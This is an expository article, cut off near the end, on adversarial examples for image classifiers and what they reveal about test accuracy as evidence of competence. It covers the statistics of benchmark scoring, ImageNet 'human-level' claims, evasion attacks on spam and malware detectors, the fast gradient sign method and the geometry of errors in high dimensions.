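# What adversarial examples showed about test accuracy as evidence of competence

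## What test accuracy measures and why it was read as competence

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Most of the research uses photographs that a model labels correctly until a researcher alters the pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The first reports, from 2013 and 2014, concerned neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical settings that training adjusts. These networks scored very well on the standard tests of image recognition. The scores were accurate, but adversarial examples cast doubt on the common inference that a system which labels nearly all its test images correctly has learned to recognise the things in them.

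### How a classifier gets its score

Image classification is a form of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answers. People collect images and give each one a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "throne". A training algorithm then adjusts the model until its answers on some of these images, the training set, mostly match the labels. A model could do well on the training set just by memorizing it, so developers score the finished model on images they kept back, called the held-out test set. Test accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered held-out images that the model labels correctly.

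In *Analysis methods in NLP*, a Stanford slide deck, Potts describes the procedure in five steps. Developers create a dataset from a single process, split it into training and test sets, build the system on the training set, measure its accuracy on the test set after all development is finished, and report the result as an estimate of the system's "capacity to generalize". The single process matters because it makes the test images resemble the training images in every way that the collection method fixed.

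A benchmark consists of a public dataset split into training and test data, a scoring rule and a ranking of models. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace the practice to DARPA, the research funder of the US Department of Defense. DARPA adopted it in the late 1980s, after researchers had spent years promising general machine vision and translation without delivering them, and the agency wanted a way to tell whether they had made any progress. Benchmarks replaced these broad promises with narrow problems and numerical scores. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the best current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy.

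### What the number guarantees

Suppose that images and their correct labels, written as pairs (x, y), come from a source that produces each possible pair with some fixed probability. Statisticians call this the distribution D. The expected error of a model f is the probability that f mislabels a fresh pair from D:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

The term in brackets equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and the symbol E stands for the average over D. Nobody can compute R(f) for photographs, because nobody can write D down. The test error, R̂(f), is the same average over the n images of the test set, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be:

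$$P\big(|\hat R(f)-R(f)|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives a margin of √(ln 40 / (2n)). *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states the bound for held-out data in this form. With 10,000 test images, the margin is about 1.36 percentage points, so a model that scores 95% has a true accuracy between roughly 93.6% and 96.4%, at 95% confidence. Four times as many images would halve the margin.

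According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the bound requires only that the test data be independent of the model, be drawn independently from one distribution, and be numerous enough for the desired precision. The model's size, the number of pixels and how the model reaches its answers do not affect the bound. A program that identifies cows by the grass under them gets the same guarantee as one that identifies them by their shape, provided that the cows in D stand on grass.

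The guarantee holds only for images drawn from D. It also concerns an average, so it determines how often the model errs but not which inputs it gets wrong. If D gives almost no probability to a group of inputs, they add almost nothing to R(f), even if the model fails on every one of them.

### Three things "competence" can mean

Someone who concludes from a test score that a model is competent at recognising objects may mean only that the model will make few errors on further images from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality strongly supports this claim.

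People who call an image classifier competent often mean that it not only labels images correctly but does so using the features that define the class, such as a dog's ears and muzzle, rather than accidental ones, such as the lawn or a watermark. Test accuracy is only indirect evidence of this. Images in which the two kinds of features suggest different classes would reveal which kind the model uses, but a test set from the same source as the training data may contain hardly any.

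The most ambitious claim is that the model succeeds wherever a capable person would, including on sketches, odd camera angles and slightly noisy pictures. This claim covers inputs far outside D. We readily make the same inference about people because long experience has shown that a person who can name a thousand kinds of object in one set of photographs can nearly always name them in another. A short test is therefore good evidence of what that person can do. (Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a given occasion.) In 2012, we had no such experience with neural networks.

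Freiesleben and Zezulka draw on the theory of psychological testing to make the missing premises explicit. They call the step from the test set to D a generalization inference. A further step, extrapolation to other benchmarks, requires evidence that performance stays stable when the data and the scoring rule change. Conceptualization, the step to the task itself, requires an argument that the benchmark captures what the task involves. Meeting the conditions for generalization does not meet the conditions for the other two steps.

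### How ImageNet scores became "human-level"

ImageNet did more than any other benchmark to encourage people to read test accuracy as competence. It was a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowd workers had sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 an annual contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. Its official measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label was not among the model's five guesses. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. In a post on Google's research blog, *Building a deeper understanding of images*, Szegedy (2014) presented the contest as a test of "image understanding".

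The organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), measured human error for comparison in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. They had an annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 test images, choosing from the full list of categories with 13 example pictures beside each. The annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, that year's winning network. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error of 12.0% on a sample of 258.

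*Deep Image* (January 2015), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, described the 2014 ImageNet winner's error as "not far from human recognition performance". A month later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". They noted similar results for traffic signs, faces and handwritten digits. Eckel (2015) wrote of their algorithm "eclipsing human understanding" in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, a post on Microsoft's research blog.

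This was weak evidence even as a comparison of two numbers. The gap was 0.16 points, while the human figure, which rests on one person and 1,500 images, has a sampling margin of about 1.1 points either way. ResNet, a network from later in 2015, had an error of 3.57%, which is below that margin, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still repeats the label "super-human" for it. But a larger gap would not have settled whether networks were as competent as people, because the two made different mistakes, and similar error rates can hide quite different abilities. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the human errors to fine distinctions, such as those among the dataset's 120-odd breeds of dog, and another 24% to the annotator not knowing that a category was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, a type of mistake the annotator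 never made, and 13% involved photographs with colour or contrast filters.

The scoring rule also distorts the results. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model gets full marks for labeling a picture of a miniature schnauzer in a street scene "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan", but no marks for listing two other kinds of schnauzer and some plausible objects from the scene.

Kaiming He and his colleagues knew most of this. They wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still failed on everyday objects in cases that are easy for people. Eckel repeated the caveat and included a remark by Jian Sun, one of the researchers, that people can easily tell a sheep from a cow, while computers sometimes get this wrong but are better than people at telling breeds of sheep apart. The idea that machine vision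 had surpassed human vision came more from the paper's subtitle and the announcement than from the paper's argument.

### A test of the test: new images from the same recipe

Test accuracy may support only a modest claim about similar inputs, but that claim can be checked. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as possible. For ImageNet, they collected images from a similar period on the photo site Flickr and hired crowd workers to judge whether each picture matched its label. They then tested a decade's worth of published models on the 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

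Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where sampling error could account for about one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had already seen drops of 4 to 10 points for a broad range of networks. The order of the models hardly changed, as these results from the 2019 study show (accuracy in percent, one guess per image):

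| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16, 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31, 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1, 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21, 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64, 64 |

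Recht and colleagues thought the drop in accuracy on their new test sets was more likely due to slightly harder images than to overuse of the old test sets. Researchers had tuned models against the old images for years, which breaks the condition that test data be independent of the model. If that had caused the drop, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Instead, each additional point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The researchers could not exclude a form of overuse that affected every model equally.

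They had some direct evidence for this. For each candidate image, they recorded its selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who accepted the label. When they chose the images with the highest frequencies, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set. When they matched the original set's frequencies, it was nearly 12 points lower. All the images came from the same pool and had correct labels.

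Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. The measured frequencies were noisy because each image had only about ten workers. The unfiltered Flickr pool contained many ambiguous pictures, and some of them received high frequencies by chance and so entered the new test set as matches for clear pictures. When Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image, the average was 80.7% for the new set and 85.2% for the old. After correction, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

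This removes much of the reason to think that the models fail on new images of the same kind. It also shows how narrow "the same kind" is, since a difference in clarity that the dataset's builders had tried to remove lowered accuracy by about eight points. The models' ranking still held, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are much stronger evidence of which models are better than of how often a model will be right.

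### From the average image to the worst one

Recht and colleagues collected ordinary images, without selecting them to cause errors. An attacker instead takes a correctly labelled image x and looks for a small change δ, the perturbation, that makes the model mislabel x + δ. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed, and a norm is the rule for measuring the change's size.

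- The ℓ∞ norm is the biggest change to any single pixel value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary geometric distance between the two images.
- The ℓ0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, counts how many values have changed.

The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file, gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.004 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.5. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 under both norms. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 would therefore allow only the first change, while an ℓ2 limit of 1 would allow only the second.

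With a norm and a budget in hand, the error under the worst allowed perturbation is

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

where p names the norm. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set this quantity beside the ordinary average in the same way, with a graded penalty in place of the count of errors. The only new element is the maximum inside the brackets: one bad perturbation within the budget is enough to count the image as an error. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model still labels correctly after an attack within the budget. Since an attack may miss a perturbation that would have worked, the measured figure can flatter the model.

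Robust accuracy is also an average over images from D, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it for a fixed model and attack. But even a perfect estimate of the average error R(f) shows only that the worst-case error R_ε(f) is between that value and 100%, because the perturbed images may be ones that D almost never produces. Drawing more test images would therefore not reveal the problem. A gain on one kind of hard image also does not ensure a gain on another. When Recht and colleagues ran their new CIFAR-10 test on a network trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, its accuracy fell by almost exactly the amount expected from the trend for the other models.

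## How small perturbations were found to defeat accurate classifiers

Two research groups published methods for finding such perturbations in 2013. One group studied the security of malware detectors, and the other was trying to interpret neural networks. Spammers had already been attacking trained classifiers on purpose for years.

### Spam filters

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier, gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer who knows the weights can compute which set of changes takes the least effort to bring the total below the threshold.

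In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how few added words would get spam past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which both add up weights but learn them differently, on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Spammers with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 well-chosen words or fewer, and those who could send test messages needed only 30. At the same rate of false alarms, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it also relied more heavily on certain words. Its most exploitable feature supplied 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, against 13% for naive Bayes, a difference that the ordinary error rate did not show.

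Both filters are linear, meaning the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recall that the idea that nonlinear classifiers were safer then became popular. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and suggested that the detector's complexity protected it. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple to fool nonlinear ones, so its failure showed little about how well a better attack would work.

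### Attacks that follow the gradient

A better attack uses the gradient, which lists how fast the classifier's score changes as each input number rises. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues started from a malicious file and repeatedly took a small step in the direction that lowered its "malicious" score. Whenever a step took the file beyond the permitted distance from the original, they moved it back to the limit. The method works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly enough to have a gradient.

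The researchers tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files that count about 100 keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. When the threshold was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake, a linear support vector machine (a classifier that keeps the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the training examples) nearly always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Support vector machines with curved boundaries were harder to evade, and neural networks seemed much harder. But the neural networks seemed strong because their scores were almost flat over large regions, where the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known harmless files, it worked on neural networks too.

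Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute for the detector on 100 files, using the real detector's answers as labels, and made files to evade the substitute. Those files evaded the real detector almost as often as files made with full knowledge of it. Biggio and Roli describe this as the first experiment to show transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

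The same paper includes a demonstration on MNIST, the handwritten-digit benchmark. A linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s labelled an altered 3 as a 7, although the image looked only faintly like a 7. The attack could change the image by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, an average of about 6 out of 255 per pixel, and the changes were easy to see. That hardly mattered for the paper's purpose, because a malware author needs a file that works and evades detection, and nobody compares it with the original.

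### Imperceptible changes to photographs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to see which characteristics of an image the network had learned to use. They expected visible changes to the background or to the object's structure, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

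For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1 and a chosen wrong label l, they set out to

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here r is the perturbation, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Exact solutions are out of reach for a neural network. The researchers therefore used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based search algorithm, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss on the wrong label. (The loss is a number that falls as the network gives that label more probability.)

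The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. They made AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, label a varied set of pictures "ostrich". The distortion, measured as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel value, averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, which is less than two of the 255 steps in a standard image file. They also attacked a car detector built on a network with about a billion adjustable settings, trained on some 10 million YouTube images, and it failed to recognise cars in the altered images.

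In the MNIST experiments, two small neural networks with test errors of 1.64% and 1.54% mislabelled every training image after adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 and 0.065. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable to people but left 51% of the answers correct. The networks could therefore withstand large changes in most directions but failed under tiny changes in a few. Greater accuracy did not make a model harder to fool. A linear classifier trained to keep its weights very small had a test error of 20%, yet fooling it on every image required an average distortion of 0.14, more than twice that required for the more accurate networks.

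Szegedy and colleagues then asked whether the perturbations depended on the particular network. They split the MNIST training set in half and trained networks A and B on the first half and C on the second. A and C had the same design, B had larger layers, and all three had test errors of about 2%. Each cell in the table gives two error rates in percent, the first at the smallest distortion that fooled the source network (about 0.06) and the second with the same perturbation enlarged to 0.1.

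| Perturbations made for | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | 100 / 100 | 26.2 / 98 | 5.9 / 43 |
| B (first half) | 6.3 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 5.1 / 22 |
| C (second half) | 8.2 / 27 | 8.2 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| Random noise | 2.2 / 2.6 | 2.6 / 2.8 | 2.4 / 2.7 |

At the smallest size, few perturbations transferred between networks trained on different halves of the images, though more than noise could account for. Low transfer is expected at this size because a minimal perturbation only just crosses the first network's boundary, so it can fail if the second network's boundary is slightly different. Enlarged perturbations better test whether the networks are weak in the same directions, and these transferred 22% to 50% of the time. These were small networks on an easy benchmark, and the paper reports no transfer rates for ImageNet.

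### Two explanations: rare pockets and too much linearity

High test accuracy seemed hard to reconcile with the finding that nearly every test image had a misclassified image very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, scattered through the space of possible images like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A real number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, even though there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a test set might never include an adversarial example even though nearly every test image has one nearby. The researchers wrote that they did not know how often adversarial examples appear.

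"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives upper limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a small change. The limits multiply to roughly 790,000. This allows for very unstable behaviour but does not prove that it occurs, because the layers need not all magnify the same change.

A year later, two of the same researchers argued for nearly the opposite explanation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks fail because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Their argument begins with a score s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, in which each of the n inputs has a weight and b is a constant. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the ℓ∞ budget. Then the score can rise by no more than

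$$s(x+\delta)-s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\delta_i\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|\,|\delta_i|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

The attacker reaches this limit by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε, or δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ), so that each change pushes the score in the same direction. If the n weights have an average size of m, the score moves by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

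A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight in a linear classifier is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The aligned perturbation, which matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the change in score averages zero with a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.017. Both perturbations change every input by the same amount, but the aligned one has about 55 times the typical effect of the random one. It could push an image whose score lies 0.5 from the threshold across it, which a random perturbation would almost certainly not do.

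### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network's score is not a weighted sum of its pixels. But Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts, because these are easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, the gradient plays the role of the weights, and one step should be enough to fool it. This is the fast gradient sign method:

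1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss J(θ, x, y), which grows as the network gives the correct label y less probability. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights.
2. Compute the gradient of J with respect to each pixel value while holding the weights fixed. Training uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to find the gradient with respect to the weights.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, discarding its size.
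4. Multiply the signs by ε and add the result to the image:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

For a linear classifier with two classes this gives the worst perturbation in the budget. For a network it is an approximation, but it needs only one gradient calculation, where L-BFGS needs many. The results were as follows (softmax regression is a linear classifier for several classes, and maxout is a type of neural network):

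| Model | Benchmark | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of unaltered digits. The budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the changes were visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this budget by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. Their best-known example used a much smaller budget. They changed each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, the 2014 ImageNet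 winner, labelled it a gibbon. This example used one picture, and the failure rates all come from the smaller benchmarks.

The one-step attack's success is evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in rare pockets, since a single step in a fixed direction would seldom land in one. Goodfellow and colleagues also took an image of a 4 and gradually increased ε along the attack direction. The network's scores changed almost linearly, and its answers stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. The errors occupied a broad region that an attacker could reach by moving far enough in the right direction.

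Goodfellow and colleagues contrasted this with RBF networks, which respond strongly only near stored patterns and so are far from linear. A simple RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the attacked images, but its average confidence when wrong was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered images. However, they noted that such networks generalise poorly, and they could not train deeper versions well.

### How well the linear explanation has held up

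Researchers soon questioned whether linearity alone explained the failures. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), described classes of images on which linear models are not vulnerable in this way. They also observed that the perturbations that fool logistic regression on 3s and 7s look very different from those that fool GoogLeNet on photographs. In the worked example above, a shift of 0.96 changes the label only if it is large enough relative to the original score, which is also a sum of 3,072 terms and may be large. So high dimension makes a large shift possible but does not guarantee that the label will change.

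*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning exactly linear within each of many small regions. The paper found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out the simplest version, in which one linear piece covers both images. But the score's slope may change only slightly at each boundary, and an attacker only needs the score to keep moving in roughly the predicted direction.

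Proofs about networks with random weights give the explanation some support. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) considers networks whose layers shrink from input to output. It proves that most inputs of d numbers have an adversarial perturbation whose length is at most a constant times the input's length divided by √d, and that small gradient steps find it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough for networks with two layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to more layers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies convolutional networks, the type that includes AlexNet and GoogLeNet. A network with random weights has not been trained, so its weakness cannot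 come from fitting the training data badly. However, the proofs do not show that trained networks fail for the same reason.

The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no universally accepted explanation for why small perturbations defeat accurate classifiers. Proposed explanations include the geometry of high-dimensional space and the position of the boundary between classes.

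### Why transfer counted against overfitting

In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment, the enlarged perturbations made for network A raised network C's error to 43%, although the two networks had no training images in common. Noise of the same size raised it to 2.7%. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, cites this kind of result as difficult to explain by overfitting to noise, which was one early suspicion. An overfitted model has fitted accidental details of its training examples, and its errors reflect those details. Networks trained on different images would then have different weaknesses, and a perturbation made for one should affect another little more than noise does.

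Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested whether a softmax regression model and an RBF network mislabeled them in the same way. When the maxout network and the softmax model were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. If the second model had picked evenly among the nine wrong digits, agreement would have been about 11%. Some digits look alike, which raises that baseline by an unknown amount, but this would not explain why the softmax model, which is linear, agreed with the maxout network so much more often than the RBF network did. The researchers concluded that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, and so are vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions. They acknowledged that this did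 not explain every shared mistake.

They also tested whether averaging many models would cancel out the quirks of individual ones. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained with different random choices, had an error rate of 91.1% under attacks designed against the whole ensemble and 87.9% under attacks designed against only one member. Again, the networks largely shared the same weakness.

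Transfer therefore shows that the errors are systematic, but not what the models have in common. They might compute similar linear functions, or rely on the same patterns in the images that predict the label but that people don't notice. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes another explanation, that networks store many concepts in few dimensions and these concepts overlap in similar ways across models. Transfer has persisted in far larger systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images altered using publicly available models still mislead commercial ones.

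### The Potemkin village argument

Early in their paper, Goodfellow and colleagues drew a conclusion about competence. The results suggest, they wrote, that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, after the sham settlements that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. It looks sound on naturally occurring images, but inputs that hardly ever occur in nature expose it as a fake. Set out in steps, the argument is:

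1. The classifier labels nearly all held-out images correctly.
2. For nearly every one of these images, there is a slightly altered version that the classifier mislabels, often with high confidence.
3. The alteration does not change what the image shows, so the correct label stays the same.
4. A system that had learned the concept behind the label would not change its answer when nothing relevant to the concept had changed.
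5. Therefore the classifier has not learned the concept, and its accuracy comes from something that merely accompanies the concept in natural images.

The experiments support the first two premises, and human judgement supports the third. No experiment in the paper tests the fourth, which is needed to conclude from these failures that the classifier did not learn the concept. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to accept a similar premise. They argued that image files discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so it is not rational for a classifier to answer differently because of changes that small.

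Whether the fourth premise is needed depends on what competence means. If it means low error on further images from the same source, the failures do not affect it. If it means success wherever a capable person succeeds, the panda is already a counterexample, without any premise about concepts. The fourth premise is needed for the intermediate claim that the classifier uses the features that define the class. At the end of their paper, Goodfellow and colleagues made the weaker claim that labelling test data correctly "does not imply that our models truly understand the tasks". This is easier to defend, because high average accuracy does not rule out failures in the worst case.

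People also make mistakes about things they understand. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) mentions camouflage and disguise as inputs that deceive human vision. A soldier can overlook a camouflaged tank and still know what a tank is. The comparison is imperfect, because camouflage hides the features that define the object, whereas the altered panda's ears and black eye patches are still visible.

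The linear explanation suggests another reason to doubt the conclusion. A classifier might respond to relevant evidence and still fail because it combines that evidence badly, adding up thousands of slight contributions without limit. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the worst perturbation for their logistic regression model had no recognisable relation to the shapes of 3s and 7s. This is weak evidence that the model mainly relied on the wrong features of the images, because the perturbation uses only the sign of each weight and so gives the smallest weight the same prominence as the largest.

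In adversarial training, a model trains on attacked versions of its examples as well as the originals. With this training, an enlarged maxout network's error under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average error on unaltered digits was 0.78%, compared with 0.94% for the original network without the training. The enlarged network may have come closer to learning the digits, or it may only have learned to resist the one-step attack used in both training and testing.

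Another experiment fits the image of a false front better than the perturbations do. Goodfellow and colleagues fed a maxout network random noise, and 98.35% of the time it gave some digit a probability above one half. This was partly because the network's ten probabilities had to add up to 1, so it could not answer "none of these". When they changed the last layer so that the network could reject every digit, it still did so 68% of the time. The network had plainly not learned to recognize images that are not digits, though its training had included no examples of them. Neither result shows what the network was responding to when it labelled real digits correctly, and we cannot judge the fourth premise without knowing that.

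## Why a low error rate can coexist with an error near almost every input

Nobody can write down the rule that separates photographs of pandas from photographs of gibbons, so nobody can say exactly where a network's rule differs from it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this difficulty by using an artificial task with a known correct rule and input distribution. Networks learned the task almost perfectly but still misclassified points close to typical inputs.

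### Two concentric spheres

Each input in the task is a list of 500 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3, both centred on the origin. The network has to classify each point by which sphere it is on, and the correct answer depends only on the point's distance from the origin.

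Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then looked for errors by following the gradient, as earlier attacks had done, but after each step they rescaled the point to keep it on its original sphere. This ensured that the correct label stayed the same and that the distribution could have produced the altered point, neither of which is certain when an attacker alters a photograph.

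The attack started from random points on the inner sphere and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Random points on that sphere are usually about 1.4 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 of them was 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although some may have existed.

### Why a few errors can be close to everything

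Suppose a network mislabels 1% of the inner sphere. The errors are as far as possible from the other points if they form a single round cap around one pole. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a cap covering 1% of the surface is about 1.27 away from the equator.

In 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is usually small, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. Only 1% of points have a height towards the pole above 0.104, so the cap begins at that height. Nearly all other points lie in a thin band around the equator, a short distance below the cap.

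Let μ be the error rate on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues proved that, whatever the model, the average distance to the nearest error can be no larger than roughly

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The table gives the distance from the equator to the largest possible cap for two error rates. The last two rows use the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image and in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, although real images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

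| Dimensions | Error rate 1% | Error rate 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.094 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

In 500 dimensions, making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance to the nearest error. A network can therefore be far more accurate than any test could confirm and still have an error near almost every point.

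The bound limits only how far away errors can be, and badly shaped boundaries could put them much closer. Gilmer and colleagues checked for this by training 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever a network still made enough errors to measure, the average distance from an input to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the bound allows for that network's error rate.

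### How a network can be right for the wrong reasons

One of the three designs was simple enough for the researchers to read off its rule. This quadratic network squares combinations of its inputs and adds them up. After a rotation of the axes, it places a point on the outer sphere if

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2+\alpha_2 z_2^2+\dots+\alpha_{500} z_{500}^2>1$$

where the z's are the point's coordinates and the α's are weights set by training. If all the weights were equal, the sum would be proportional to the squared distance from the origin, which is the right quantity. The network is perfect exactly when every weight lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

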